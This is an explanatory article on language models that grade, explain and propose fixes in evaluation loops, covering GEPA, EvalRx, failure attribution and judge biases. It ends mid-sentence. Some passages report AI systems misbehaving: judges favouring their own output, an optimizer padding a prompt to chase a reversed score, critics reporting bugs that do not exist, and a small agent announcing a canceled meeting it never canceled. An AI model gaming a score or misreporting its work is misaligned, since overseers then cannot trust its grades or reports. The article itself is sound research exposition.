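# Language models that explain failures and propose fixes in evaluations, and their bias toward their own output

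## Scoring, explaining and proposing fixes in an evaluation

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and grading the output. A large language model (a program trained on text to produce text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) often answers in prose, and no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Many developers therefore use another language model to do the grading. Some also have a model read the failures, explain what went wrong and suggest a change, and then retest the system with that change. This cycle is called an evaluation loop. It can run for many rounds with little human attention, so it matters whether scores rise because the system has improved or only because the grading has become more lenient.

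### A support ticket with a missing deadline

Suppose a shopkeeper writes to a support desk. Her card reader stopped connecting to the till after an update, restarting both did not help, and she needs a repair or a replacement by 14 June, when a street market opens. A language model summarizes the ticket for the support staff: "Card reader no longer connects to till after update. Restart did not help. Customer wants repair or replacement." The summary is accurate, but it is bad because it omits the deadline, so the staff will not know to hurry.

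A model that scores the summary might return only a grade, such as 7 out of 10. An explanation would be that the summary leaves out the date by which the customer needs the reader. A further step is to propose a fix. One option is to add "by 14 June" to this summary, which helps one customer. Another is to add a line to the summarizing model's instructions (its prompt) telling it to state any deadline. This may help with thousands of later tickets, but it may also do harm, for example if the model starts inventing deadlines for tickets that have none.

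A single reply from a model often contains a score, an explanation and a proposed fix, so the three are easy to confuse. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training models to write research proposals, separates them. A judge scores each proposal by marking it pass or fail on every item in a checklist. For each failed item, the judge also returns the offending passage, a description of the issue (the explanation) and a minimal corrective edit (the fix).

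Explanations also differ in scope. "The summary omits the deadline" describes one output. "The model drops dates that come in the last sentence of a ticket" is a diagnosis, which is a testable claim about what causes a group of failures. A developer could refute it by moving the dates to the first sentence and finding that they still go missing.

### The roles in a loop

Language models usually play four of the roles in such a loop, and an ordinary program plays the fifth.

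| Role | What it does | On the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | Produces the output under test | Writes the summary without the date |
| Checker | Decides correctness by fixed rules | Searches for "14 June" and returns a fail |
| Judge | Scores an output or compares two | Returns 7 out of 10 |
| Critic | Describes in words what is wrong | "The summary leaves out the customer's deadline" |
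| Proposer | Suggests a change to remove the failure | "Add to the prompt: state any deadline" |

Where it applies, the checker is usually the safest of these. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer does not match the expected pattern. For example, a checker that searches for "14 June" will fail a summary that has "14/06". A model-based grader can handle that variation, but its verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human experts.

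OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a worked example with code, uses a task much like the ticket. The target model summarizes about 70 sections of a regulatory document on an injectable drug. One check computes the fraction of a section's chemical names that appear in its summary. Another gives full marks to summaries within 20% of 100 words and deducts marks outside that range. A third compares the wording of the summary and the section, and GPT-4.1 acts as judge. A loop generates new prompts until the combined score passes a target such as 0.8, or until it runs out of retries and alerts an engineer. The judge is instructed to respond with a single number between 0 and 1, so it gives no explanation for its score. For the chemical-name check, a developer can at least list the missing names.

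### Where model critics and model judges came from

Model-written critique started as an aid to human graders. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that a person who checks a model's work carelessly will reward answers that merely look good. They trained a model to summarize some aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. One of their examples resembles the lost deadline. The question was about the setting of a story that takes place inside the video game Minecraft, and the answer placed it in a medieval kingdom. After a critique that the answer should mention the video game, a revised answer did so.

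In the main experiment, human labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight model-written critiques to read. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries where the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, labelers caught it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Seeing critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9. To check whether labelers were simply accepting bad critiques, the writers of the misleading summaries judged the validity of the critiques labelers submitted. They found 71% valid from labelers with help and 73% from those without.

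The same work gives a reason to treat scoring, explaining and fixing as separate abilities. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could state the flaw, and found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew. Critiques helped the larger models revise their answers, but revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the best. Sampling several revisions without critiques and keeping the best of those looked stronger still. These were 2022 models and the gaps may well have changed since, but it is still unsafe to assume that an accurate score comes with a good explanation, or that a good explanation comes with a good fix.

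A year later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. When both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did much to justify model-based grading, but it excludes ties and verdicts that flipped when the answers changed places. When those are included, the two figures for the opening questions drop to 66% and 63%, where chance would give 33%. GPT-4 thus agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, though that level of agreement was not very high.

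In the same study, when a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's written judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 had noticed something the raters missed or whether a fluent justification is persuasive regardless of whether it is right.

### Three ways to ask for a grade

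The simplest request is for one score, such as the 7 out of 10 above, which takes one call to the judge per answer. Zheng and colleagues caution that a judge scoring this way may miss subtle differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

Alternatively, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. When the summary with the deadline is next to the one without it, the difference is hard to miss. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 15 pairs for 6 systems to 190 for 20. The order in which the answers appear can also bias the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 judged them consistently in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. To address this, they ran both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won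 twice.

The remaining format is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For the ticket it might have five: the summary names the device, describes the fault, mentions the failed restart, states the deadline, and adds nothing that the ticket lacks. The example summary meets four of the five. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, turns such verdicts into a score for a model like this:

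$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{criteria met, over all questions}}{\text{criteria set, over all questions}}$$

For the ticket alone, four of five criteria are met, so the score is 80. Because the formula pools criteria across the whole benchmark, a question with ten criteria counts twice as much as a question with five. By contrast, another judge might read the same checklist for guidance and then return one number from 1 to 10. That judge might deduct one point for the missing deadline, or four, and nobody could tell which from the number.

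Researchers have not settled which format is most accurate. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best-known faults of model judges (sensitivity to order, a preference for longer answers, a preference for their own text) were documented mostly in pairwise comparison, and that awarding points against defined criteria is a different task. But *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys recovered the order of quality levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely did so when they scored with a rubric. A GPT-5.4 grader in that study also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared pairs. Rubrics can also leave gaps. In a Thai bar-exam study from the same review, the grading regulation did not cover a point that divided three examiners. Of 26 model judges, 22 scored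 in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

Developers can combine these formats. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that shows the judge two answers together with the rubric, and a developer can add a reference solution to any of the formats. On a small set of math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference, but in only 3 of 20 when Zheng and colleagues first had it solve the problem separately and then put that solution in the grading prompt. GPT-4 could already solve at least some of these problems, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

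A rubric is useful in a loop that must also repair the output, because a failed criterion identifies the flaw to fix. This only works for flaws that the rubric's author thought of. If no criterion covers deadlines, a summary that gets them wrong can still score 100.

### From a grade to a repair

A second summary of the same ticket might include the deadline but call the card reader a printer, and it might also get 7 out of 10. The two failures need different fixes, but a developer who has only the scores cannot know that. *STRIDE* (2026) argues that a grader that compresses a long chain of reasoning into one number gives many different errors the same value, so the number doesn't show how to correct any of them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) observes that some grading models write out their reasoning before they give a score, but that developers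 who use them for training typically discard the reasoning and keep the score.

A model can even score low without having done anything wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive program around the model, it scored 95%. Someone had to read the failures to discover this, which is slow work. In *EvalRx*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) cite the cost of expert review as a reason to automate diagnosis, but warn that models can produce fluent conclusions with no valid statistical support.

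Developers can already buy parts of the process. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* rewrites a prompt on the basis of good-or-bad ratings, written critiques and grader results, and its documentation recommends supplying detailed critiques along with the ratings. It also warns that the new prompt may do worse than the old one on specific inputs. (OpenAI plans to shut down the platform behind this version on 30 November 2026.)

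The same model can fill every role. Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained one model as both writer and critic, expecting the critic to have any information the writer had about its mistakes. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used one model to write, grade and identify authorship, changing only the instructions, and noted that this calls the grader's neutrality into question. If the model that writes a fix also grades the result, the grade may reflect authorship instead of quality, and scores would then rise even though the support desk was still missing its deadlines.

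Researchers disagree about how often LLM judges favor their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that judges' apparent preference for their own unlabeled work disappeared under statistical controls, but that labeling work as the judge's own raised its score.

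## How a model gets from a failed test to a proposed fix

A score alone is rarely enough to choose a fix, so developers usually also give the proposer the ticket, its summary, the prompt that produced the summary, and the checker's output, such as "14 June not found". If the target model works in several steps, they add an execution trace, a log of each step's input, output and tool calls.

Grading often produces useful text as well as a score. A compiler that rejects a program reports the line and the reason, but reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a model's weights to raise a score) normally uses only the score of zero. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a language model can learn more from each attempt by reading this text than by training on the score.

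### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) improves a system's prompts and leaves the model's weights alone. The developer supplies the system, a set of cases, a way of scoring them and a budget of rollouts. One rollout is one run of the system on one case, including the grading. GEPA divides the cases into feedback cases, which the proposer may read, and validation cases, which only supply scores for choosing between prompts. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at first holds only the original, and repeats these steps:

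1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Run it on three feedback cases and record the trace.
3. Call a feedback function, which returns a score and a piece of text for each case.
4. Show the proposer the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the text, and have it write a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three cases, and discard it unless the score rises.
6. Run a surviving prompt on all the validation cases and add it to the pool.

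If the system has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time, in rotation. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation cases. Agrawal and colleagues then scored that candidate on a separate held-out set, because GEPA had already used the validation scores to choose it.

The developer has to write the feedback function, but the text it returns can be simple. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the feedback lists the relevant articles the system has not yet retrieved. For IFBench, which tests whether a model follows constraints such as "answer only with yes or no", it lists the constraints the answer met and those it broke. In PUPA, a trusted model gets help from an untrusted one and must not leak the user's personal details. The feedback for PUPA only splits the score into quality and leakage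 parts.

The instructions to the proposer are also short. They tell it to infer a detailed description of the task, read every response with its feedback, and include in the new prompt any niche facts about the task and any general strategy that worked. They do not ask for a testable cause, so any diagnosis the proposer makes stays implicit in the new prompt.

One component of the HotpotQA system writes a second search query after the system has summarized the results of the first. Its original prompt was one line naming the two input fields and the output field. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini runs to several hundred words. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and tells the model to search for what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. In its example, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question concerns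 the wider region, so the model should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. Advice like this comes from a handful of cases and may be useless or harmful on others, so the choice of which candidate prompts to keep matters a great deal.

Suppose GEPA has three candidate prompts for the support desk and three validation tickets, with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Ticket with a deadline | Ticket without one | Ticket with two faults | Average |
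| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| "State any deadline" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| "List every fault" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A greedy search would now revise only the deadline prompt, which has the highest average. GEPA considers every candidate that has the best score on at least one ticket, unless another candidate makes it redundant. The deadline prompt scores best on two tickets and the original on one, so GEPA picks them for the next revision with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The fault prompt doesn't score best on any ticket, so GEPA excludes it even though its average is higher than the original's. The original remains a candidate because it handles tickets without a deadline best, and a later revision might keep that strength and add the deadline. This method is called Pareto selection, after the Pareto frontier, the set of options that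 no other option beats on every measure. On four tasks, Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, while greedy selection in the same program raised it by 6.1.

### Gains and sample counts

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, on six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task. The scores are percentages on held-out cases:

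| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (obeying constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
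| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, and used about a sixth as many rollouts. GRPO did clearly better on AIME, perhaps because written advice helps less there than practice does. In most of these runs GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, but training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap between the two methods.

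The paper also claims that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But that prompt beat the original by only 1.7 points, or about five of the 294 test cases, and GRPO finished below the original. GEPA's advantage is much more convincing on HotpotQA and HoVer, although the ratios there are smaller.

GEPA also works on models whose weights a developer cannot change. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. TextGrad and Trace, two earlier optimizers that also read written feedback, reached 59.1 and 56.3 with the same scoring and feedback functions, so GEPA's search method seems to matter as well as the text it reads. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, which suggests that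 many of the lessons were about the tasks rather than one model's quirks.

The developers made these measurements themselves, but a lenient judge probably doesn't explain the gains on tasks such as HotpotQA and HoVer, where the right answers or documents are known in advance. GEPA will optimize for a score even when the score is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the score on AIME problems, and GEPA produced a prompt padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, and most of the model's responses ended with the answer placeholder instead of an answer.

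### Choosing which failures the proposer reads

GEPA takes its three feedback cases from a shuffled list, regardless of what the current prompt gets wrong. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) collected 458 revised prompts, from GEPA and several variants of it, that had all beaten their predecessors on the three cases. Only about half also improved on the full validation set: 233 beat their predecessors, 54 tied and 171 did worse. The size of the gain on three cases barely predicted the size of the gain on the full set (the correlation was 0.08).

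AdaGEPA replaces at most one of the three cases with one that targets a known weakness. In one task, the target model tracks what a customer wants during a dialogue. If the current prompt's stored scores are high for the customer's intent but low for details such as dates, AdaGEPA swaps in a dialogue that tests those details. The rest of GEPA is unchanged, and the swap needs no extra model calls. Choosing all three cases this way brought early gains that later stalled, and swapping in a random case did not help.

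In the main comparison, with five runs per task, AdaGEPA finished 0.7 to 3.0 points ahead of GEPA on the validation cases for all six tasks. Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison twice on Schema-Guided Dialogue, the customer-dialogue benchmark they had used for most of their controls. Halfway through the budget, AdaGEPA led by 1.8 points in one repeat and 1.6 in the other. By the end, it trailed by 0.4 points in the repeat with five runs and was level with GEPA in the one with ten.

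AdaGEPA's lead on new dialogues shrank too. In the first study, its prompts at half the budget beat GEPA's at the full budget by 7.7 points on familiar services, on a score that counts a case as correct only if the model got every detail right. In the ten-run repeat of the same comparison, AdaGEPA led by 1.3 points on familiar services and trailed by 1.4 on unfamiliar ones. AdaGEPA probably finds good prompts sooner, but there is much less evidence that it finds better ones in the end.

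### Can a model find the step that failed?

GEPA checks whether scores rise, but not whether its proposer has diagnosed a failure correctly. Researchers have tested diagnosis more directly on agents, systems that take many actions in sequence, often with tools. An agent's early mistake can go unnoticed for dozens of steps before the final answer comes out wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures of systems in which several agents cooperate. A model reads the log of a failure and must name the responsible agent and the step at which the decisive error occurred. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would have followed had the agent acted correctly at step $t$. A step is decisive if

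$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

and the benchmark's answer is the earliest such step.

The definition concerns a run that never took place, so the answers depend on expert judgment. Three experts read the logs and, where necessary, visited the websites the agents had used. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first annotations, which they settled by discussion. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous. Some of the model answers the benchmark marks wrong may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

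Even so, the first results were poor. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. But when Zhang and colleagues added up the verdicts for one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Developers can apparently use a model's combined verdicts to decide which component to inspect first, even when the model is wrong about most individual runs.

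Results have improved a lot since then. *FALAT* (2026) searches back through the dependencies between steps instead of asking for an answer outright. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted current models. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each approach found the exact step. The short logs come from automatically generated teams of agents, and the long ones from a hand-built system.

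| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| *FALAT* | 46.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8 | 35.7 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The percentages for the three newest models are consistent with test sets of only about 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes a score by 3.6 points and the differences among these models mean little. Strong models still seem to miss the exact step in about half of short logs and most long ones. A near miss can be useful, however, and *FALAT* came within five steps of the right one in up to 53.4% of long logs.

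A model's internal activations may contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers (probes) on the activations of seven small models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. But the probes had an advantage over the prompted models because they were trained on labeled failures. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal states only partly distinguish the root-cause step from other steps, so it is unclear how much the answers could improve without further training.

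Sometimes a failure can't be traced to a single step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which an outdated search result leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent follows it faithfully, and a checker notices the problem late. It recommends ruling out a broken test or environment before blaming the agent, and recording the cause as unresolved if there isn't enough evidence to choose between possible causes. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" shows why the test should be checked first. The agent's answer was right, but a model required to name a faulty step in one of those runs would have named one anyway.

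### Critics that invent problems

Researchers can also get better explanations by training a model to write them. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), building on critique experiments by Saunders and colleagues. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The trained critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

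The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. These models are long out of date, but the trade-off still matters for an evaluation loop. A critic that reports more suspicions will tend to find more real faults but also report more false ones, and when no human reads the list, each false report may lead to an unnecessary fix.

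### When the record of a failure makes it recur

An accurate error message can also do harm, depending on how the loop presents it. When an agent calls a tool incorrectly, most agent programs add the failed call and the error message to the model's context and ask it to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this makes small models less likely to repeat the call. For a context $C$, a failed call $a$ and its error message $e$, the corrective gain is

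$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, e)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes exactly that call next. If the record of the failure does its job, $G$ is positive. It was negative on average for all six models in the study, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

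The obvious explanation is that such small models do not understand error messages. To test it, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral note $n$ which acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The increase in log-probability then splits exactly into two parts:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, n) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying the call}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, e) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, n)}_{\text{reading the error}}$$

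Copying accounted for 83% of the increase. In a program-repair task, reading the error made the models slightly less likely to repeat themselves, so the message helped a little, but copying had an opposite effect many times larger. In the tool-calling task, reading the error slightly increased repetition, perhaps because the message repeated the tool's name and the faulty argument.

Making the error message shorter or more detailed had almost no effect, as expected if copying is the problem. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase, and replacing it with only a note that the first attempt had failed worked about as well.

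Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks:

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model saw the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Model saw a description instead of the call | 33% | 16% |
| Program deleted the attempt from the context | 33% | 80% |
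| Model saw the call and the error, but the program blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the attempt caused by far the most repetition. It put the model back in the context that had produced the failure, and since the model always chose the most probable next token, it made the same call again. In one task, the model had to write a converted distance to a file, and it made the same faulty call five times in a row when repeats were allowed. Blocking repeats led it to keep the faulty call and add pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

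The effect was milder in the larger models of each family, and it is unclear from the experiments whether it persists in models hundreds of times larger. It also does not carry over directly to GEPA, whose proposer reads failed outputs but writes a new instruction instead of another attempt. Loops that show a model its failed attempt and ask it to try again are more exposed to the effect. Self-Refine works similarly, showing a model its earlier drafts.

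### A plausible explanation, a correct one and a useful fix

In Gumaan's experiments, the better explanation of a failure did not lead to the more useful fix. Copying explains most of the small models' repeated calls, though anyone reading the logs might plausibly conclude that the models fail to understand errors. Blocking exact repeats, a fix based on the copying explanation, cut repetition from 31% to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks than before. It had other problems, such as announcing that it had canceled a meeting instead of calling the tool that cancels one. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls raised the share of solved tasks from 42% to 58% but did not clearly reduce repetition. The instruction seems to have helped for a different reason than the one it was based on, though 24 tasks are too few to find out what that was.

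The same confusion could easily arise at the support desk. Suppose a critic says the summaries omit deadlines because they appear in the last sentence of the ticket, and a proposer adds the line about stating any deadline to the prompt. More summaries now include the deadline, so the fix is useful. But perhaps the model had been dropping deadlines wherever they appeared, because the old prompt asked for a very short summary and never mentioned them. A developer who accepts the critic's diagnosis might spend a week rearranging tickets to move important details out of the last sentence. The developer couldn't tell from the higher score that the diagnosis was wrong, because the new line works whichever explanation is true.

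## Testing whether the explanation is right and the fix works

To learn why the summaries omit deadlines, the developer has to test the explanation separately from the fix. GEPA keeps a new prompt if scores rise, whatever the reason. EvalRx, an open-source system by Liu and colleagues, tests both the explanation and the fix. Its agent, a strong language model, studies a target model's failures, proposes causes and tests them. It then searches for a fix and compares the repaired model with the unchanged one on new cases.

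### The hypothesis contract

Because a diagnosis has to be testable, EvalRx's agent must write down what result would support it before running the test, in a hypothesis contract. For the support desk, a contract might look like this:

| Part | On the tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The model omits deadlines because they come in the last sentence |
| Affected cases | Tickets with one deadline, in the last sentence |
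| Expected direction | Moving the deadline to the first sentence makes the model include it more often |
| Test | Summarize 100 such tickets in both versions and have a checker search for the date |
| Required evidence | A rise of at least 20 points, with a p-value below 0.05 after correction for other tests |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if moving the deadline made no difference. The rival explanation, that the old prompt specified a very short summary, predicts no change when the deadline moves, so this test can distinguish between the two explanations.

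EvalRx then freezes the contract so the agent cannot change it after seeing the result. Otherwise, an agent that found no effect in the 100 tickets could keep checking subgroups, such as the 30 longest tickets or those about card readers, until one showed an effect by chance, and report that one.

The process has five stages, M1 to M5. In M1 and M2, the agent probes the target model on a set of exploration cases and records how the model fails and which measurable signals accompany the failures. One such signal is how often the answer changes when the question is reworded. In M3, the agent writes and freezes the contracts. The tests run in M4, and each hypothesis comes out as supported, refuted or inconclusive. In M5, the agent searches for a fix and compares the fixed model with the unchanged one.

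### Correcting for many hypotheses

An agent can produce explanations much faster than a person can check them. In one investigation of a small model's errors in sorting words, EvalRx took 44 measurements. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about two of them would look significant even if none reflected a real effect.

To limit this, EvalRx uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

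$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false findings the developer will tolerate. It then accepts the first $k$ findings. Suppose the agent tests five explanations for the missing deadlines and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.20 and 0.60. With $q = 0.05$, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. A stricter rule that held every test to 0.05/5 = 0.01 would accept only the first. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of accepted findings will be false on average. EvalRx can also use e-values, a different measure of evidence with a similar procedure that works even when the tests depend on one another.

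In the word-sorting investigation, 15 of the 44 measurements went through this screening and seven passed. In the investigation of ChartQA (questions about charts), nine of 26 went through it and one passed. If an agent first picks the nine most promising signals out of 26, correcting for nine tests instead of 26 is too lenient. The ChartQA signal would pass either way, because its p-value was about one in a million and would stay below 0.0001 even after multiplication by 26.

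A bigger weakness is that Liu and colleagues reused the exploration cases to test hypotheses and choose fixes, though they acknowledge that a separate validation set would be cleaner. Suppose the model happened to do unusually badly on the exploration tickets with late deadlines. That accident would suggest the last-sentence hypothesis and then help confirm it. Neither freezing the contract nor correcting for multiple tests would prevent this.

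Liu and colleagues did not reserve cases for testing EvalRx's hypotheses because, they say, some failures had very few examples. In pilot runs, testing on held-out cases left few supported hypotheses to guide the search for fixes. The samples may have been too small to detect real causes, as they believe, but some of the unsupported hypotheses may have been wrong. They did reserve unseen cases for the final comparison of each fix, so the evidence that EvalRx's fixes work is stronger than the evidence that its diagnoses are right.

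### From prompts to weights

EvalRx sorts fixes into four tiers and starts with the lowest the developer allows. L1 fixes change the prompt. L2 fixes change the scaffold, the program that runs the model, for example by having the model transcribe a chart before answering. The first three tiers also include tools and extra computation at answering time, and none of them changes the model's weights. L4 fixes change the weights by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and need a human's explicit approval.

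Starting low makes sense because a developer can read and reverse a new line in a prompt much more easily than a change to billions of weights. A small change can still do harm, though, so every fix has to pass the same rule:

$$A = \mathbf{1}[\text{Verify}(h)] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\Delta_{\text{target}} > \delta_{\min}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{non-target}} \le \rho_{\max}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{tier} \le L_{\max}]$$

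Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. EvalRx adopts the fix as the new version of the system only if $A = 1$, so it rejects a fix that fails any one condition.

- $\text{Verify}(h)$ holds if the hypothesis $h$ behind the fix passed its frozen test.
- $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the improvement in the faulty behavior on held-out cases, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest improvement worth having.
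- $R_{\text{non-target}}$ is the damage to other behavior, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the most the developer will accept.
- $L_{\max}$ is the highest tier the developer has approved.

Suppose the line about stating any deadline raises the share of summaries that include a deadline from 60% to 85%. But the model also starts inventing deadlines for tickets that have none, and the share of accurate summaries for those tickets falls from 97% to 94%. With $\delta_{\min}$ at 5 points and $\rho_{\max}$ at 2, EvalRx would reject the fix because the 3-point drop exceeds $\rho_{\max}$.

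EvalRx measures damage against the original system as well as the current version. Otherwise, five fixes that each lowered scores elsewhere by 1.5 points could all pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points. After promoting a fix, EvalRx is supposed to start again on fresh cases. But in the published experiments it promoted at most one fix per combination of model and task, so nobody yet knows whether its gains would accumulate over many rounds or begin to undo each other.

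### Gains across models and tasks

Liu and colleagues tested EvalRx on text, image and audio tasks with four model families (Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron). For the main results, the agent was Claude Code running Opus 5, and the targets were much weaker models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5 2B. Average accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model family and input type, by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points (mean 5.8).

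The gains varied a lot between tasks. The four models gained an average of 10.8 points on ChartQA but only 1.6 on Spatial457, a test of spatial reasoning about images, where two of them did not improve. The choice of agent seems to matter less. When Liu and colleagues repeated the text tasks with Google's Antigravity running Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, compared with 14 of 16 for Claude Code. The average gain was 5.1 points with Antigravity and 4.7 with Claude Code.

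These averages are probably a little too high, because EvalRx uses the same held-out comparison to measure a fix's gain and to help decide whether to keep it. Chance gains raise the average, but chance losses don't lower it, because a rejected fix counts as no change. Suppose a batch of worthless fixes each changed ten verdicts in a test set of 125. If EvalRx accepted any improvement, the batch would still show an average gain of about 1 point. A stricter threshold would reduce that gain, which is already too small to explain an average of 5.8.

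### Counting fixed and broken cases

A fix can break many outputs and still show a net gain. Suppose one new prompt fixes 12 summaries and breaks 2, while another fixes 40 and breaks 30. Both give the support desk ten more good summaries, but the second could easily be changing many summaries more or less at random.

The usual check is a paired test, which runs both versions on the same cases and looks only at the cases whose verdict changed. If the fix made no real difference, each of these would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like a coin toss. For $b$ fixed cases and $c$ broken ones, where $b$ is larger, the p-value is

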